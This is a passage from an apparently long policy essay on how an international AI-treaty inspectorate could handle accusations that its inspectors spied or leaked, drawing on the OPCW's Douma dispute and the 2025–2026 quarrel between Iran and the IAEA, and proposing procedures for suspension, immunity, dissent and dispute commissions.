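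Arias replied that the two men were not whistleblowers and had "manifestly incomplete information". The mission had done most of its analysis in its last seven months, after Whelan left and Henderson stopped supporting it. During that time it received laboratory results, examined many witness interviews and consulted three outside experts on the cylinders. The OPCW also reported that Whelan had agreed in writing to the interim report of July 2018. In 2023, another OPCW investigation blamed a Syrian air force helicopter. The investigation consulted another toxicologist, who found the symptoms broadly consistent with very high concentrations of chlorine. Maté (2026), in *‘Highly Protected’*, objects that this expert assessed only selected witness accounts.

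Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019) argues that the leaked papers disprove the claim that managers doctored a draft, but confirm a dispute among the staff. This seems fair for the early draft, which listed a "non-chemical" incident as one possibility without ruling out a chemical attack. But the final report should have mentioned the German advice and explained why the mission set it aside. Without that explanation, readers can't tell whether the mission had better evidence or just found the advice inconvenient.

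Whelan challenged his punishment, a censure and a lifetime ban from OPCW jobs, at the International Labour Organization's tribunal. Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated* reports that the tribunal set aside the OPCW's disciplinary decisions of 2020 and 2022 because the OPCW had not properly informed him of the charges. The tribunal awarded him €20,000 in damages; he had first asked for €350,000. It did not rule on what happened in Douma. The judgment shows that the OPCW mishandled Whelan's case but does not prove a cover-up, although his supporters have treated it as proof of one.

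The OPCW could be right about Douma and still have treated its critics badly. The deputy to Arias, the head of the OPCW, led an inquiry into people who had complained about the organisation and had been unable to meet Arias. According to Maté, one of the OPCW's complaints against Whelan was that his letters to Arias contained Highly Protected information. If so, Whelan got into trouble partly for reporting a concern to Arias, who could presumably have seen the same information himself.

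### The accusations between Iran and the IAEA

Iran and the IAEA accused each other of misusing confidential information. At the end of May 2025, the agency told its Board that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. The source could have been an insider, a hacker or a diplomat who received the documents lawfully.

Iran accused the agency of passing Iranian nuclear secrets to Israel. On 12 June the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, and the next day Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States joined. Iranian officials said the agency had helped make the attack possible. In early July, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation, and the agency withdrew its remaining inspectors from the country.

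| Claim | What outsiders know |
|---|---|
| Iran obtained and studied confidential IAEA documents | The agency called its evidence conclusive, but no outside body has tested it in public |
| The agency gave Iranian secrets to Israel | Iran alleges this, and no independent body has confirmed it |
| Leaks from the agency helped saboteurs | Iran alleges this as well |
| Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites under IAEA inspection | Both governments acknowledge it |
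| Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites | The IAEA and Western governments report it, and Iran has declined talks on resuming inspections |

Iran was still making the accusation in September 2026, when its state news agency published *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (IRNA, 2026). Saboteurs had attacked Iranian nuclear sites, but they may not have needed the IAEA's help. Israeli agents stole a large archive of nuclear documents from a Tehran warehouse in 2018, so Israel had sources inside Iran.

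Iran has a better case that the agency's information does not stay confidential. The IAEA sends its reports on Iran to member governments as restricted documents, and journalists often quote them within hours. They did so on 13 November 2026, days before the Board met to discuss the latest report. These leaks could easily come from governments, and they do not show that any inspector worked for Israel.

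Inspectors have still not returned to the bombed sites. Another war began on 28 February 2026 and damaged more nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In November, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, proposed "incremental steps" towards inspections, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports. Iran declined talks for now, saying the security situation made them impossible, according to the Austrian news agency APA's *Iran lehnt Vorschlag für Gespräche zu Atominspektionen ab* (2026).

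On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the IAEA's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Nobody outside Iran could account for its highly enriched uranium, some of it near weapons grade. Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible would mean blaming the victim, according to the state broadcaster PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

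### How an accusation can help a state end inspections

An accusation of spying is useful to a state that wants fewer inspections, since no inspectorate can prove that it has no spies. An investigation takes months, and the host can refuse access while it continues. Even an honest finding of "insufficient evidence" leaves some doubt.

The accusation can also be true. Iraq was partly right to accuse UNSCOM of spying, but it also used the spying to discredit inspections it had obstructed from the start. Iran had reason to worry about who knew the layout of its nuclear sites, since two governments had just bombed them. It also had reason to keep inspectors away if it wanted to hide its remaining uranium. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

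The bombing probably contributed more to the loss of access than the accusations against the agency did, because it gave Iran a stronger and more popular reason to keep inspectors out. By November 2026, Iran was also citing an American reward for information about its nuclear programme, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Such a reward makes any visitor to a nuclear site look like a possible informant, even an inspector who doesn't intend to claim it.

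The remedy a host proposes can indicate its motives. A government worried about one inspector would name that person, share some evidence and accept a replacement. Iran could already refuse individual inspectors, and had done so in 2023. If a government rejects every replacement or also asks for cameras to be removed, it probably objects to the inspections themselves. But this isn't proof of bad faith, because the government might sincerely believe that a rival controls the whole inspectorate.

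A host that could stop all monitoring for three weeks by accusing an inspector would have time for a large forbidden run. In the previous section's example, 1,000 H100 chips performed about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days. At the same efficiency, 10,000 chips would perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three weeks, more than three times the cap in that example. The host would gain much less if the power meters and network taps kept recording.

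Accusations can also be self-serving. A manager in the inspectorate could call a critic a leaker to avoid answering the criticism, and a rival government could forge evidence against an assessor who was about to report a violation.

### Immunity and the lack of a court for spies

Inspectors need some protection from arrest, or a host country could jail the ones it disliked. Under a 1946 convention, ordinary UN officials have immunity for what they say, write and do in their official capacity. The immunity exists for the UN's benefit, and the Secretary-General has a duty to waive it when it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests.

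The Chemical Weapons Convention protects its inspectors more strongly. During an inspection, they have much the same protection from arrest and prosecution as diplomats. The OPCW's Director-General can waive this immunity, and the convention's confidentiality annex specifically mentions waiving it after a serious breach.

Immunity for official acts should not cover spying for a government, because spying is not part of a UN official's job. American courts could therefore convict the two Soviet UN employees arrested in New Jersey. But a spy who collects secrets during a real inspection is harder to prosecute, because the inspection itself was an official act. If a host suspects an inspector who has diplomatic protection, it can usually only expel the inspector and ask for a waiver of immunity.

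No international court could try an inspector accused of spying. The International Criminal Court deals with genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, so any trial would have to be in a national court.

Each country that could try an accused inspector presents difficulties. The host would be keen to prosecute, but it might also have invented the charge. The inspector's home government would be unlikely to punish its own agent. The country where the inspectorate has its headquarters might be more neutral, but its laws may protect only its own state secrets. An AI treaty could require every member to make it a crime for inspectors to pass on confidential information, and to either try suspects or extradite them, though governments would probably still find reasons to spare their own spies.

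The inspectorate's strongest penalty would therefore usually be dismissal. But under UN case law, an organisation that dismisses someone for fraud must show "clear and convincing" evidence that the fraud was highly probable, according to Modulaw's *Case Law Digest 2025* (2025). The UN Appeals Tribunal has applied the same standard to other serious misconduct (UNAT, 2026). In one case from the digest, the UN refugee agency dismissed an employee in Uganda over allegedly false medical invoices. The investigator had not checked whether the clinic's isolation unit existed, and the employee won compensation.

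Secret intelligence is difficult to use under these rules. *When the Exception Becomes the Rule* (Fishman, 2021) explains that the International Labour Organization's tribunal requires accused staff to be shown all the evidence behind a disciplinary decision. Suppose the FBI tells an inspectorate that an assessor is meeting a Chinese intelligence officer, but will not let the assessor see the evidence. The inspectorate could not safely dismiss the assessor on that information alone. The rule protects spies in some cases, but without it a government could have any inspector removed by making a secret accusation to the head of the inspectorate.

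After such a tip, the inspectorate could look for evidence of its own. One method is to give each suspect a slightly different copy of a document. Varying four sentences, with two wordings each, gives 16 distinct copies (2⁴). If one version reached a rival government, investigators would know whose copy had leaked, although a colleague could have stolen it. The method fails if the spy describes the document from memory.

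### A procedure for an AI inspectorate

An AI inspectorate could take precautions quickly on weak evidence but require strong evidence before punishing an inspector. The time limits below are suggestions.

| Step | Timing | What it requires | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend access on full pay | Within a day, with a review every 30 days | A specific and plausible allegation | A security officer, then an outside reviewer |
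| Send a replacement | Within two days | No finding of guilt | The inspectorate, from a list the host has already accepted |
| Investigate | Up to six months | Preserved logs, devices and emails | Investigators from outside the inspectorate |
| Dismiss | After the accused has answered written charges | Clear and convincing evidence that the accused has seen | The head, with a right of appeal |
| Waive immunity | After a serious breach | Evidence that a court could use | A small panel of judges |

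The suspension should bar the accused inspector from both sites and files, because they could do as much harm with files as on site. Full pay would make it clearer that the suspension is not a punishment. The inspectorate should keep the inspector's name secret for as long as it can. If the investigation clears the inspector, the inspectorate should tell everyone who heard the accusation.

Member states should choose the outside investigators before there is a case, so that the head of the inspectorate can't pick sympathetic ones. None should come from the accused person's country or the country making the accusation. The head should have no control over an inquiry into their own critics; the OPCW's inquiry was weak in this respect. The investigators should also be free to look into the accused person's complaints, since someone who leaked information may also be right about a cover-up.

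The inspection body should also check the accused person's earlier work. If the person always inspected with a partner, the partner's separate account would show which findings need another look. If the person was an assessor who worked alone, a colleague would have to put the same questions to the AI reviewer again. The host should have to preserve the relevant records until these checks are finished.

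### Protecting inspectors who disagree

An inspector who believes a report is wrong needs a way to object internally before contacting a journalist. The inspectorate could let any team member attach a written dissent to the report and require the small review group proposed in the previous section to answer it before publication. An office outside the control of the inspectorate's head could hear complaints about managers. Giving confidential information to that office, or to the head, should never count as a breach of confidentiality.

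The dissent need not reveal a company's secrets. An inspector could identify a disputed record by its hash, and authorized reviewers could examine the record in the sealed room. Member states would then know that the inspector disagreed and roughly why, without receiving any training code.

Rules against retaliation are of limited use if staff don't trust the body that enforces them. In February 2025 the International Labour Organization's tribunal dismissed the claims of Francesco Zambon, a World Health Organization official who said he had suffered retaliation for reporting inappropriate conduct. Six campaign groups expressed "deep concern" in the Whistleblowing International Network's *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon*. The tribunal may have judged the evidence correctly, but other staff could still conclude that reporting is risky. If a manager punishes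 someone soon after that person complains, an AI inspectorate could require the manager to prove that the punishment would have happened anyway.

The inspectorate also has to decide what happens when internal complaints fail. A total ban on speaking publicly would help managers hide mistakes, while unlimited disclosure could reveal secrets the inspectorate had promised to protect. A reasonable compromise would let inspectors say publicly that they disagree with a finding, and summarise their reasons, once the review group has answered them. They would still have to keep code, sources and informants' names secret.

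A spy could abuse this system by filing false dissents to discredit an accurate report. The reviewers should therefore judge each dissent on its evidence, regardless of who filed it. Reviewing false dissents would waste some time, but ignoring a true one because its author seemed suspicious would do more harm.

### Keeping inspections going

The treaty should specify that an accusation does not interrupt monitoring. The host would receive a replacement inspector, and the cameras, seals, power meters and network taps would keep working. If the host turned off this equipment or refused everyone on the list of accepted inspectors, the inspectorate would report a denial of access separately from the accusation. The inspectorate would therefore need a spare inspector for every important job, which would be expensive because so few people are qualified.

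A host could still accuse one inspector after another. If the treaty included the yearly limit on unexplained refusals suggested earlier, accusations made without evidence could count towards it. Those backed by evidence would be exempt, even if they later proved mistaken, so the limit would not discourage states from reporting them in good faith.

Iran accused the IAEA as a whole, and an inspectorate can't credibly investigate itself. The OPCW has a standing commission for disputes over confidentiality, which can consider breaches that involve both a member state and the organisation. Its rules appear in the OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2013), and member states changed them again in *Amendments to the Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2022). An AI treaty could set up a similar commission, with members from outside the two leading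 powers and the authority to examine the inspectorate's access logs.

A commission could help with a dispute over leaks, but it could not protect a host country from attack. If other states bombed a data centre that inspectors had recently visited, the host government would probably shut the inspectors out, whatever the commission found about them.
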